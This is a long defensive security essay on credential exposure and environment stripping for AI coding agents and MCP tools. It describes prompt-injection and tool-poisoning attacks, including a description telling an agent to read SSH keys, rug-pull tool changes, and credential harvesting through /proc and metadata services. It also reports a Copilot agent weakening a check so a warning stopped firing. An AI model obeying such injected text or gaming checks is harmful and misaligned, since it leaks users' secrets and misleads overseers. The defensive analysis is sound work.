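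The SDK once had a default-deny rule for settings. In September 2025, when Anthropic gave the Agent SDK its present name, version 0.1.0 stopped reading settings files unless the programmer asked for them through the `settingSources` option, so that programs would behave the same on every machine. Later releases went back to reading user, project and local settings when the programmer leaves the option out, as the command-line program does. Codex's defaults moved in the same direction, probably for a similar reason, since people expect an agent to work in a script as it does in their terminal.

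Programmers can still choose a narrower start:

| Option | What it leaves out | What still applies |
|---|---|---|
| `--setting-sources user`, or `settingSources` without project settings | The project's settings files and `.mcp.json` | The developer's own settings and managed settings |
| `--bare` | The project's hooks, skills, custom commands, subagents, plugins and MCP servers | The project's `env` block and some helper commands |
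| `--settings '{"disableAllHooks": true}'` | All hooks except those the organisation or the SDK program supplies | Everything else |

Despite its name, `--bare` keeps a project's environment variables while leaving out the parts that obviously run code. A malicious `PATH` can therefore still change which programs the agent's commands run. Leaving out project settings altogether is safer for a repository written by strangers.

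None of these options hides the developer's credentials from commands. By default, a shell command that the model requests receives Claude Code's environment, including all twelve variables in the sample. Setting `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB=1` makes Claude Code remove Anthropic's and the main cloud providers' credentials, including `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, from the environments of shell commands, hooks and local MCP servers, while keeping them for its own requests. Because this is a denylist for particular services, those processes would still have any password in `DATABASE_URL` and access to `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`.

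Another approach is to keep a credential out of the shared environment. The `awsCredentialExport` setting names a command that prints Amazon credentials, and Claude Code gives them only to the part of itself that contacts Amazon's model service. But Anthropic notes that shell commands can still read any Amazon credentials already in the environment, so the developer has to remove those separately.

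Claude Code uses an allowlist for environment variables in one narrow case. A hook can send a web request instead of running a command, and it can put an environment variable in the request's header only if the hook's definition names that variable. An administrator can add a second list, and the variable must then be on both. An allowlist is practical here because a web request usually needs one token, while a shell command may need almost any variable.

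### What subagents inherit

The main agent can give part of a task to a subagent, for instance to search a large codebase. Unless the subagent's definition narrows them, it starts with these:

| | What the subagent gets by default |
|---|---|
| Tools | The main agent's tools, including those from MCP servers |
| Permissions | The session's permission rules and mode |
| Instructions | Its own system prompt and, for most subagents, the project's `CLAUDE.md` |
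| Context | The task as the main agent describes it, without the earlier conversation |
| Environment | The same variables for any command it requests |

The subagent loses the conversation but keeps the main agent's authority, much as exec replaces a program's memory but keeps its user ID. Anthropic designed it this way mainly because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once. The design also helps confidentiality a little, because a token printed earlier in the conversation does not reach the subagent unless the main agent repeats it. But the subagent can request `env` and print the token again. The subagent's report goes back to the main agent, so a hostile web page that the subagent reads can influence both.

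A subagent's definition can include an allowlist of tools. A subagent that can only read and search files, for example, cannot run `env` or push code. Developers can also forbid particular subagents with a permission rule such as `Agent(Explore)`, which is important because a repository can supply its own subagents, with hooks and MCP servers. Claude Code blocks some of those hooks and servers until the developer has trusted that exact folder, and trusting a parent folder is not enough.

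### The case for loading project files

Leaving out a project's files makes the agent worse at its job. Without `CLAUDE.md`, it may run the wrong test command, use a different package manager or edit files that a build script will overwrite. It can learn some of this by reading the code, but `CLAUDE.md` is meant to record conventions that otherwise only the team would know.

Shared settings also contain protections. Donenfeld and Vanunu's examples of ordinary hooks include one that blocks changes to production files. A team may also commit a rule that stops the agent's file tools from reading `.env`. `--setting-sources user` removes these protections along with any hostile settings, so it can leave the agent with fewer restrictions in a familiar repository.

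In a cloud session, Claude Code works on a fresh copy of the repository on another machine and never reads the developer's user or local settings. The repository may therefore be the only practical place for some settings. Anthropic tells developers to commit any setting they want in a cloud session, though they can also set variables on the cloud environment.

`CLAUDE.md` is also less risky than an `env` block. A hostile instruction file can lead the model to request something harmful, but so can a README, which the agent will probably read anyway. The permission rules apply to the request in either case. A hostile `PATH` or hook never goes through the model, so those rules can't stop it.

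For an unfamiliar repository, it would make sense to load the project's instructions and deny rules and ignore its environment variables, hooks and servers. Claude Code already separates restrictions from grants before the user trusts a project, but the two main options for limiting what it loads at startup don't make the same distinction. `--setting-sources user` drops the project's restrictions, and `--bare` keeps its variables.

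## Credentials an agent can reach without an environment variable

If a developer starts an agent with `env -i`, the agent gets an empty environment, with none of the twelve sample variables. But it still runs under the developer's user ID, so it can often find the same credentials elsewhere.

| Variable removed | Where the agent may still find the credential |
|---|---|
| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | `~/.aws/credentials`, or the metadata service on a cloud machine |
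| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | `~/.git-credentials`, where Git can store tokens as plain text |
| `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` | The ssh-agent socket itself, whose path the agent can search for |
| `DATABASE_URL` | A `.env` file in the project |
| Any of the four | The starting environment of another process, through `/proc` |

### Files and sockets

Removing `HOME` does not hide the home directory, because any program can look it up in the system's list of users. Anthropic's list of files to keep away from an agent includes those that hold logins for Google Cloud, Azure, Docker and Kubernetes, package-registry tokens (`.npmrc` and `.pypirc`), and private keys, and read-only access is enough to steal any of these credentials.

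Ordinary tools open credential files on their own. grith's *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads* (2026) traced Claude Code and Codex while each added input validation to a small web service. Both agents ran npm, which reads `~/.npmrc` whenever it starts, so both sessions opened a file containing a registry token that the task didn't need. grith was preparing to launch a security proxy for agents, but anyone can repeat this part of its test.

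A sandbox around shell commands can block these reads, but the harness's own file-reading tool may run outside the sandbox. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, guidance for running Claude Code, therefore blocks directories such as `~/.aws` and `~/.ssh` both in the sandbox and in that tool's permission rules. It lets GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, run outside the sandbox so that `gh` can use a token file the agent cannot open. The permission rules must also forbid `gh auth token`, because that command prints the token.

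Deleting `SSH_AUTH_SOCK` hides only the location of ssh-agent's socket, which any process running as the developer can still use. Docker's socket is more dangerous, because a process that reaches it can usually start a container that has access to the host's files. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents as automated jobs, GitHub blocks both usual paths to that socket so that an agent cannot start a container outside its firewall.

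### Reading another process's environment

On Linux, the file `/proc/<pid>/environ` contains the environment a process received at exec. Other processes with the same user ID can normally read it, so an agent started with `env -i` under the developer's user ID can still read the variables of the developer's editor or of a program running in another terminal.

In grith's trace, Claude Code tried to open this file for 752 processes and succeeded for 256, including Firefox, Slack and the program that manages the desktop's stored passwords. Codex didn't try to open any. The purpose of Claude Code's scan is unclear. grith says it was collecting the shell's variables, which it claims a program launched from a terminal cannot get any other way, but exec had already passed those variables to Claude Code. The trace covers only one machine and doesn't show what Claude Code did with the files' contents.

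The harness's own environment is exposed in the same way. Microsoft (2026) found that Claude Code's GitHub action gave shell commands a cleaned environment, but its file-reading tool could still read the API key from `/proc/self/environ`. Anthropic blocked that tool from sensitive `/proc` files in version 2.1.128, on 5 May 2026.

### GitHub's isolation test

GitHub had tried to limit how long tokens stayed in the environment. Its firewall program, which runs agents in a container, used `LD_PRELOAD` to load a library into the programs those agents ran. The first time a program asked for a protected token, the library returned the value and deleted the variable.

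A log in GitHub's *Verify token removal from /proc/self/environ* (2026) shows that `COPILOT_GITHUB_TOKEN` was still readable in `/proc/self/environ` after the library had called `unsetenv`. Exec copies the environment into a region of the new process's memory, and `/proc` displays that region. `unsetenv` removes an entry from the program's list of variables but normally leaves the original text in memory. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, responded by changing the library's check to look only at the list, so the library would no longer warn about a token left in memory. An automated reviewer pointed this out after a maintainer had already merged the change.

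In April, an automated GitHub test called Secret Digger examined the boundary more thoroughly from inside the agent's container. GitHub's *Same-UID /proc environ exposes token-like pre-exec environment material* reported that processes under one user ID could read each other's starting environments. Calling `clearenv()` emptied the program's list of variables but left the original values readable. Starting the process with `env -i` kept those values out of its memory.

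In GitHub's *Same-UID /proc environ exposes inherited secret-like env keys*, a made-up marker was visible in 30 of 30 trials. A process could block the reads by marking itself non-dumpable, a Linux setting that restricts inspection by other processes. However, a later GitHub report found that a reader that had already opened the file could keep reading it. Reads across user IDs failed. In another report in the series, an attempt to read the environment of process 1, which ran as root, also failed.

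The tests recorded only variable names and lengths. The "token-like" variable they kept finding was `AWF_ONE_SHOT_TOKENS`, which lists the names of variables to protect, according to the GitHub change that introduced it. The tests therefore found a real gap but did not show that a secret had leaked through it.

The reports do not record a fix, and they were due to expire within days. *Environment Variables*, a page of the firewall's documentation, describes a `/proc` mounted with `hidepid=2`. Two of the reports suggested this option, but it hides only other users' processes. It hides root's process 1 from the agent but does not hide two processes from each other if they share a user ID.

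GitHub's better protection is to keep real keys out of the container. When its API proxy is in use, the agent's environment contains a placeholder instead of the Anthropic key, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it. This doesn't cover every token. According to the same documentation, when someone starts the firewall with `sudo -E`, it passes `GITHUB_TOKEN` into the container by default.

### The cloud metadata service

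An agent in the cloud may have no credential files, but its machine often has a role, an identity with permissions in the company's cloud account. Programs on the machine get temporary keys for that role from the metadata service, usually by sending a web request to 169.254.169.254. The service normally answers any process that can reach it, regardless of the process's environment or user ID. An agent that can run `curl` can request the keys and use the role's permissions.

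Cloud providers restrict who may attach a role. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) notes that AWS limits which roles can be passed to a machine and that Google Cloud requires permission to act as the attached account. These checks apply to the person or program setting up the machine, but once the machine is running, its processes share the role.

The usual defence is to block the address. GitHub's firewall blocks every address beginning 169.254, according to the company's *Daily Security Review* (2026). NVIDIA makes the block a fixed rule in NemoClaw, its sandbox for agents, and says removing the rule would require a separately designed service to hand out the credentials.

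### An experiment on cloud-hosted agents

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes three ways in which a hosted agent can end up with authority nobody meant to give it:

- A coding agent needs a shell to run tests, and its commands inherit the container's API keys. A README tells it to run a command that sends those keys to an attacker.
- A development agent runs in a sandbox but can start the company's build pipeline, which has production credentials. By writing a script for the pipeline to run, the agent gets the use of them.
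- A company-wide assistant has its own login. An employee who cannot open a repository asks the assistant to fetch the code.

In the last two cases, the agent's own environment could be empty.

Goel also ran a small experiment that gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, for reading files, writing files, running shell commands, making web requests and starting a pipeline. The agent faced each of four situations ten times without a defence and ten times with one, for 80 runs. Goel counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by reading a secret or using a privileged tool it did not need.

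| Situation | Defence | Unsafe runs, before and after | Tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shell is available for a task that needs only file tools | Allowlist of tools | 40% → 0% | 70% → 60% |
| A repository file contains hostile instructions | Filter on content | 90% → 50% | 100% → 100% |
| Environment variables contain secrets | Cleaned environment | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
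| A pipeline script sends secrets out | Policy check | 100% → 0% | 100% → 100% |

In Goel's test, cleaning the environment worked every time and did not stop the agent from finishing. That is good evidence that the filter is worth having, but the test concerned secrets in environment variables. Goel did not test whether an agent with a clean environment would then open a credential file or query a metadata service.

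The samples are also small. A defence that failed a quarter of the time would still produce ten clean runs in a row about 6% of the time. Goel tested a single model in made-up situations, and presents the rates as an illustration, not an estimate of how often deployed agents misbehave. The content filter's result seems the most informative, because half the runs still went wrong when the attack arrived as text the agent had to read for its task.

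### A separate user and a smaller file system

If the agent runs under its own user ID, the kernel prevents it from reading the developer's `/proc` environments, and file permissions can keep it out of the developer's home directory and sockets. The developer then has to grant it access to the project, and programs it creates there will belong to a different user, which is inconvenient on a laptop. If the harness holds a key, the commands it runs also need a different user ID from the harness, because otherwise they can read the key from it.

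A container can hide credential files from an agent. It has its own process list and file system, so the agent sees only the host directories that someone mounted. The mounts act as an allowlist for files, but mounting the home directory exposes every credential file in it, and even a project mounted read-only may contain `.env`. Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, so where a kernel flaw would be too great a risk, Anthropic suggests a virtual machine or gVisor, a layer that handles most system calls itself.

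Limiting a coding agent to a short list of mounts is difficult because builds need compilers, libraries and scripts from all over the machine. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent has read-only access to the host's file system, with empty directories laid over selected paths. This is much closer to a denylist, so a credential in an unexpected place stays readable unless file permissions protect it.

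Apache Magpie's layered design starts with a clean environment as "layer 0," then adds a file sandbox, tool permissions and confirmation for actions that other people will see.

### Credentials that last for minutes

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds a copy. Making them expire after a few minutes leaves a thief less time to use them. A service can also check which program is requesting a token before issuing it. *AI Identity* (2026) explains how SPIRE, an open-source system for identifying programs, checks a process's Unix user ID, container image and cloud machine before giving it a credential.

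That check may be too coarse for agents. If the harness and a command chosen by the model share a user ID and a container, SPIRE would need some other property to tell them apart. Expiry also doesn't help much against an agent that misuses a token immediately.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes storing keys in hardware so that an attacker cannot copy them, with a separate key for each service. An agent could still be persuaded to misuse a key, so the design adds limits signed by a person and approval for individual actions.

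Another approach is to fill in the secret for a single command. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes a wrapper, `asm-exec`, that replaces a reference such as `{{resolve:secretsmanager:prod/key}}` with the real value when it starts the command, so the model receives only the reference. But the value ends up in the command's arguments, which any user on a Linux machine can read through `/proc` by default. While the command runs, this can expose the secret more widely than an environment variable would.

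### One request through a proxy

A credential proxy lets an agent use a secret it never receives. The proxy runs outside the agent's container and adds the credential to outgoing requests. Codex cloud, by contrast, removes secrets before the agent starts.

Suppose an agent needs to list the open pull requests in a private GitHub repository, and its container has no network connection except to the proxy. Following the design in Anthropic's guide, the request goes like this:

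1. A command in the container prepares a request to `api.github.com`, without a token. A variable such as `HTTPS_PROXY` directs it to the proxy.
2. The proxy answers in GitHub's place, with a certificate that the container has been set up to trust. The command encrypts its request to the proxy, which can decrypt and read it.
3. The proxy compares the request with its rules. These might allow reading pull requests in this repository and nothing else.
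4. If the request passes, the proxy adds the token, opens its own encrypted connection to GitHub and sends the request on.
5. GitHub replies to the proxy, which logs the exchange and returns the list to the command.

Without step 2, the proxy could identify only the host a command was connecting to and could not add a token. The extra certificate is a burden, and some programs ignore proxy settings, so they cannot connect from this container. Anthropic's alternative is an MCP server that passes the agent's request to a service outside the container, which then logs in.

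Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a product of this kind made by their employer, Corvic AI. From inside its sandbox, they made an authenticated request to GitHub, then looked for the token in the environment, in twelve common credential paths and in the headers their program had prepared. They also sent requests to three services that echo what they receive, to see whether the proxy would attach the token to requests for the wrong host. All 16 checks gave the secure result, and neither of two cloud metadata addresses responded.

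The basic mechanism worked on a small set of tests that the vendor chose. The researchers did not test redirects, which might carry a credential to another host. A separate connection to an economic data service failed because the proxy put the key in a header, while the service expected it in the web address. No secret leaked, and the connection worked once someone corrected the setting.

### Misuse without theft

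If a proxy's token has permission to delete a repository, the proxy will add it to a deletion request unless a rule forbids that. Kenney and colleagues used their own judgement to score eight threats before and after adding their proxy, on a scale up to 25. The threat from a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the threat from a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The smaller drop makes sense because hiding a token does not reduce what GitHub allows its holder to do.

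An agent can also send stolen data to an approved destination. If it is allowed to post comments on GitHub, it can copy private code into a public comment without seeing a token.

GitHub Agentic Workflows does not let the agent write to GitHub directly. The agent reads through one MCP server and submits proposed changes to another, which holds them until the agent has exited. Ordinary code then checks that each type of change is allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes unwanted content such as web addresses. These checks can stop spam and many leaks, but a misleading code change in a single, properly formatted pull request would probably pass, and a person would have to catch it.

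### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes this kind of misuse at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, `SYSX`, where it recorded statistics and where the company's billing file was stored. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

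The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the user and its own directory, and no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. A setuid program is in a similar position because it acts on its caller's requests with its owner's privileges.

Checking file names would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files, more might be added, and some users might have good reason to write there. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

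An agent can be a deputy for anyone whose text it reads. Suppose a developer's token grants access to a public repository and a private one. A stranger opens an issue in the public repository, asking the agent to include a configuration file from the private one in its reply. The stranger can't read that file, but the agent can, and a proxy that checks only the destination will approve both the read and the reply.

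### Passing access explicitly

Hardy's solution was a capability system, in which a capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. Linux capabilities, which are pieces of root's power, have little to do with this. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. It would use the matching capability to write to each file. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

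Unix can do something similar with file descriptors. In an example from UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher with limited access of its own opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler. If the user asks for the billing file, the launcher can't open it, and the compiler is never involved. Any process that holds an open descriptor can use the file, which is dangerous when a program passes one on by accident, as with Bishop's leaked descriptor 9.

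The harness could give the agent answering the issue only enough access to read the public repository and post one comment. The stranger's request for the private file would then fail, however persuasive it was, because the agent would hold nothing that referred to that file. Kenney and colleagues similarly recommend treating tokens as narrow capabilities. A GitHub token limited to one repository is fairly close to this, although anyone who copies it can use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

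Capabilities work less well when one task needs both kinds of access. A model chooses which capability to use as it works, based partly on text that an attacker may have written, whereas the compiler's programmer made that choice in advance for each line of code. A model writing public release notes from private code needs permission to read the code and write the notes, so a hostile comment in the code could cause it to publish a password.

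Somebody also has to decide what the agent can access before it starts work. A developer who asks an agent to find out why a build is failing may not know which repositories and services are involved until the agent has looked. The agent must either stop to ask for more access, perhaps several times, or start with enough access for whatever it might find.

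## Where an agent's tools differ from a program loader

Stripping a setuid program's environment rests on five assumptions:

1. The kernel marks the moment when privilege changes.
2. The filtering code knows which variables matter.
3. The caller can influence the program only at the start.
4. Inherited data has a fixed meaning.
5. The protected program is trustworthy.

Agent launches usually break all five at least partly, and some of the Unix programs broke one or two. An allowlist of variables can make up for a missing privilege marker and an incomplete list of dangerous names. It does little about tools that change while the agent runs, or about tool descriptions that the model follows as instructions.

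### A marker for the change of privilege

An ordinary setuid launch meets this assumption because the kernel sets AT_SECURE. But the flag stays at zero when telnetd starts `login`, when sudo starts a command, and normally when a harness starts a tool.

An allowlist works without a marker because any program can build a small environment from the listed variables each time it starts another program. The TypeScript MCP library does this for every local server.

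A harder problem is that an agent can become less trustworthy without starting a new program. Once it has read a stranger's bug report, it may be following the stranger's instructions, in the same process and under the same user ID. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) models a software substitute for AT_SECURE, called taint tracking. When the agent reads untrusted content, the harness flags the session, and from then on even a minor action such as writing a file needs a person's approval. The study simulated the reviewers, though, and real people might start approving requests without reading them.

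### Knowing which variables matter

glibc comes closest to meeting this assumption, because its list covers its own variables, while the other denylists mostly cover other people's programs.

The table collects the results for the sample environment. It splits the twelve variables into three groups of four:

- **Everyday:** `PATH`, `HOME`, `TERM` and `LANG`
- **Code and redirection:** `LD_PRELOAD`, `PYTHONPATH`, `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` and `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`
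- **Credentials:** `SSH_AUTH_SOCK`, `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY`, `GITHUB_TOKEN` and `DATABASE_URL`

Each number is how many of the four get through with the caller's value. The figures for sudo assume that `secure_path` is on.

| Rule | Kind | Everyday | Code and redirection | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glibc, for a setuid program | Denylist | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| InetUtils telnetd before 2026 | Denylist | 4 | 3 | 4 |
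| InetUtils telnetd 2.8 | Allowlist, empty by default | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sudo with `env_reset` off | Denylist | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| sudo with `env_reset` on | Allowlist | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| run0 | Fresh process | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP library for TypeScript | Allowlist | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MCP library for C#, by default | No filter | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| deepseek-tui, for MCP servers | Allowlist | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Bernstein, for coding agents | Allowlist | 4 | 2 | 1 |
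| Gemini CLI, name patterns alone | Denylist | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Codex commands, by default | No filter | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Codex commands, name filter on | Denylist | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Codex commands, `core` | Allowlist | 2 to 4 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenClaw 2026.3.7, inherited variables | Denylist | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| OpenClaw 2026.3.7, overrides for `bash -c` | Allowlist | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code commands, by default | No filter | 4 | 4 | 4 |

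Every denylist in the table lets through at least one credential and at least two of the variables that can load code or redirect a program. The allowlists let through neither, except for deepseek-tui's and Bernstein's, whose developers added the risky names on purpose. A developer writing an allowlist only has to know what one program needs.

The table counts names and ignores values, so a hostile `PATH` scores the same as an ordinary one.

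### Tools that arrive while the agent runs

The dynamic loader loads most of a program's libraries before the main function starts. A program can load more later, as the static programs in CVE-2025-4802 did, but its own code determines which ones it requests. An agent gets its list of tools from other programs after it starts, and that list can change during the session.

Under the Model Context Protocol, tool discovery works like this:

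1. The harness connects to a server and sends a `tools/list` request.
2. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, usually a description in ordinary language, and a schema that sets out the arguments.
3. The harness adds the definitions to the text the model reads. Some harnesses give only the names at first and let the model search for the rest.
4. The model chooses a tool, largely by reading the descriptions, and writes the arguments. The harness sends them to the server in a `tools/call` request.
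5. The server's answer goes into the conversation, where it can influence what the model does next.

A server that changes its list of tools can notify the harness. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then fetches the new list without reconnecting. This is useful, but it also means that the agent may use different tools from the ones a developer approved earlier that day.

Security researchers call a malicious change of this kind a rug pull. In an example from *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, a user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper v1.0." Its provider later changes it to search the user's Documents folder for financial files and upload them, but keeps the name and version number. A harness that stores approvals by tool name would not ask for approval again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, reported in March that current clients did not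 alert users when a definition changed.

The notification is no defence, since a hostile server can leave it out. When maintainers of the protocol's software library rejected a report about rug pulls, they wrote that protection should come from the harness's review of tool calls, "not a notification the attacker controls." But someone reviewing a call to the wallpaper tool would see the same name as before. A harness could instead fetch the tool list on its own schedule and compare it with the copy the user approved.

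MCP servers change often. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers, and 370 had moved their network address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so Kraishan could not count changes to them.

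Comparing definitions would still miss changes in what a tool does. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers. From day 22 to day 77, the same seven tools' answers differed from their original ones, while every server still reported its original version number.

An allowlist of environment variables is applied before any of this happens. It still limits what a changed tool can steal from the environment, but it doesn't affect which tools the agent finds or what they do. Controlling those requires an allowlist of servers and tool definitions, which the harness has to check again whenever the list of tools changes.

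### Descriptions that the model may obey

Environment variables mostly have stable meanings. `GIT_SSH_COMMAND` is dangerous, but anyone can look up what Git does with it, and Git does the same thing every time. Even on Unix, though, a variable's meaning sometimes changed between programs. `telnetd` treated `USER` as a name, while `login` could read the same text as a command-line option.

A tool description has no fixed meaning. The model reads it to learn what the tool does, and nothing in the format separates a description from an instruction. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool named `security_check` whose description tells the agent to read the user's private SSH key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the agent first reads the key with an ordinary file tool. The agent never calls `security_check`, so sandboxing that tool would not help.

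Wang and colleagues tried 1,348 attacks of this kind on 20 model configurations, using tool lists from 45 real servers. The attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, and 72.8% of the time against o1-mini. More capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they followed instructions better. The researchers recorded only which tool call the model wrote and did not check whether it did any harm, and the models they tested are now old.

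In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) describe tests from July 2026 in which the tools were actually executed. They tested 18 models against 45 attack scenarios in 12 setups (11 agent frameworks and one plain connection to the model). In each run the agent had a legitimate server with five file and web tools, a malicious server with poisoned definitions, and a folder containing a planted secret. The user made a harmless request. A separate web server recorded anything that reached the attacker's address.

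Of the 9,215 runs that gave a usable result, 22.9% were counted as vulnerable, but the agent leaked the secret in only 255 runs, or 2.8%. In most of the other vulnerable runs, the model made a call the attacker wanted, but the call either only read the secret file or went to a dummy tool on the malicious server that sent nothing onward. A real attacker's tool would have received whatever the model put in the call, so the true risk probably lies between the two figures.

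The choice of model mattered most:

| Model | Vulnerable runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Newer Claude models did far better than older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor. Wang and colleagues' finding about capable models therefore no longer holds in general. None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions, and nine of the twelve setups had overall rates within three percentage points of each other.

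The best results are impressive, but glibc provides a different kind of protection. A loader that applied a hostile `LD_PRELOAD` in 1.5% of setuid launches would have a serious security flaw, because an attacker could keep trying. Shaikh and Montaruli also based their scenarios on published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data, and did not adapt the scenarios to each model. In four of Claude Sonnet 5's ten vulnerable runs, the model identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the call anyway.

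Such attacks seem to occur outside the laboratory, but rarely. Kraishan scanned code from 14,353 servers and found no openly poisoned descriptions, though the scanner could have missed disguised ones. But *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, about one in 600, and a single actor was behind more than half of the activity. The marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

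### Scanning, pinning and tool allowlists

Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that looks for commands, encoded text and unusual length in tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they told the model to use a related tool. Like other denylists, it missed attacks that its rules didn't cover, including attacks in other languages, attacks phrased as company policy, and attacks that arrived in a tool's output.

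They also recommend pinning, in which the harness stores a hash (a short fingerprint) of each definition when the user approves it and raises an alarm if the definition changes. They did not test this. Pinning should catch a rug pull that rewrites the description, but it would miss a description that was already poisoned when the user approved it.

Pydantic AI happened to block the 14 scenarios in which the malicious server copied a legitimate tool's name, because it refuses to register two tools with the same name. Those scenarios are the closest in the study to `LD_PRELOAD`, since the malicious `read_file` competes with the real one just as a preloaded `readdir` does. A framework can reject duplicate names without interpreting tool descriptions, and other frameworks could easily add the same check.

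An allowlist of tool names doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted tool with harmful arguments, such as sending an email to the wrong person. In Aljumaily and colleagues' small test environment, such a list would have admitted 27 of 33 working attacks, because most of them used permitted tools this way. Careful checks on the arguments reduced the number admitted to 6, and permissions tied to the specific task reduced it to 1. sudo's developers dealt with the same problem in environment variables when they added tests for the values of `TZ` and `TERM`.

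Even a harmless tool call can have different effects in different versions of a server. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a request to GitHub's MCP server to create a repository, giving only its name. Version 1.4.0 creates a private repository, while version 1.3.0 creates a public one. If a company rolls back from 1.4.0 to 1.3.0 while an agent is working, a call meant to create a private repository could create a public one. Pinning the exact server version avoids this. Pinning only the tool definition is not always enough. For example, the database server DBHub changed how it enforced read-only mode without changing the relevant definition.

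### A trustworthy program

Environment stripping assumes that the program being started is more trustworthy than the source of its environment, which is true of setuid programs, telnetd and sudo. With agents, the MCP server that the harness starts may be hostile, and the model may be acting for a stranger. An allowlist of environment variables still helps, because it also keeps secrets from the program being started.

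Environment stripping cannot withhold the data that a program needs for its job. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built a text-recognition tool with a valid signature from its publisher. The tool worked as advertised, but it also kept documents from earlier calls and hid them inside its next request to the text-recognition service it was allowed to use. The signature did not prevent this because it proved only who had published the code. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts the files and network addresses a tool can reach, blocked every direct transfer to an unlisted address but missed every hidden transfer.

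The researchers then generated 91 variants of such malicious tools. An allowlist of network destinations stopped all 71 that sent data to the attacker's own address. It missed the other 20, which used an approved address, because their requests looked like normal traffic.

The paper's remedy resembles run0. For each call, the system starts a fresh copy of the tool from a process that has never held user data, and gives it only the data that the call's destination is allowed to see. Tests detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, compared with leaks in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs under the other defences. The remedy depends on someone labelling the data and deciding which destinations may receive it, which few developers do today.

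### A default-deny launch for a code-repair agent

Suppose a team wants an agent to fix failing tests in a public Python project, where anyone can open an issue or submit code. The agent runs unattended in a container that the team deletes afterwards. It needs to read the code and the issues, run the tests, and leave a patch. This sketch uses Claude Code as the harness:

```sh
cd /work/repo && exec /usr/bin/env -i \
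  PATH=/opt/repair/bin:/usr/bin:/bin \
  HOME=/home/repair TERM=dumb LANG=C.UTF-8 \
  ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL=http://model-proxy:8080 \
  ANTHROPIC_API_KEY=placeholder \
  /opt/repair/bin/claude --setting-sources user \
  -p "Find out why the tests fail and fix the code."
```

The harness receives none of the developer's twelve sample values. Five of the names are still present, but the script supplies their values. The API key is a dummy that a proxy outside the container replaces with the real one.

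The script handles only the variables and the path to the harness. Other components have to enforce the rest:

| What the launch permits | Enforced by | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six variables with fixed values | `env -i` in the launch script | Inherited credentials, `LD_PRELOAD`, a hostile model address | Tests that expect `DATABASE_URL` or `JAVA_HOME` fail until someone supplies a value |
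| Default command search limited to directories that only root can change; harness started by its full path | The script and the container's file permissions | A false `git` or `python` from the repository | Tools that the project installs for itself need full paths, and new system tools need a new container image |
| One MCP tool, for reading this project's issues, with a pinned definition | A relay that compares each tool list with the approved copy | New tools and rewritten descriptions | Someone has to write the relay and review every change |
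| The team's managed settings and a fixed list of MCP servers | Claude Code, reading files that only root can change | Hooks, variables and servers that a stranger adds to the project | The project's own hooks and deny rules stop working too |
| No real credentials in the container | The model proxy and the issue server, which hold them outside | Theft of a key or token | Two more services to run, and the agent cannot push its patch |
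| Two network destinations, the model proxy and the relay | The container's network rules | Uploads to other addresses, and requests to a cloud metadata service | The agent cannot download packages or read online documentation |

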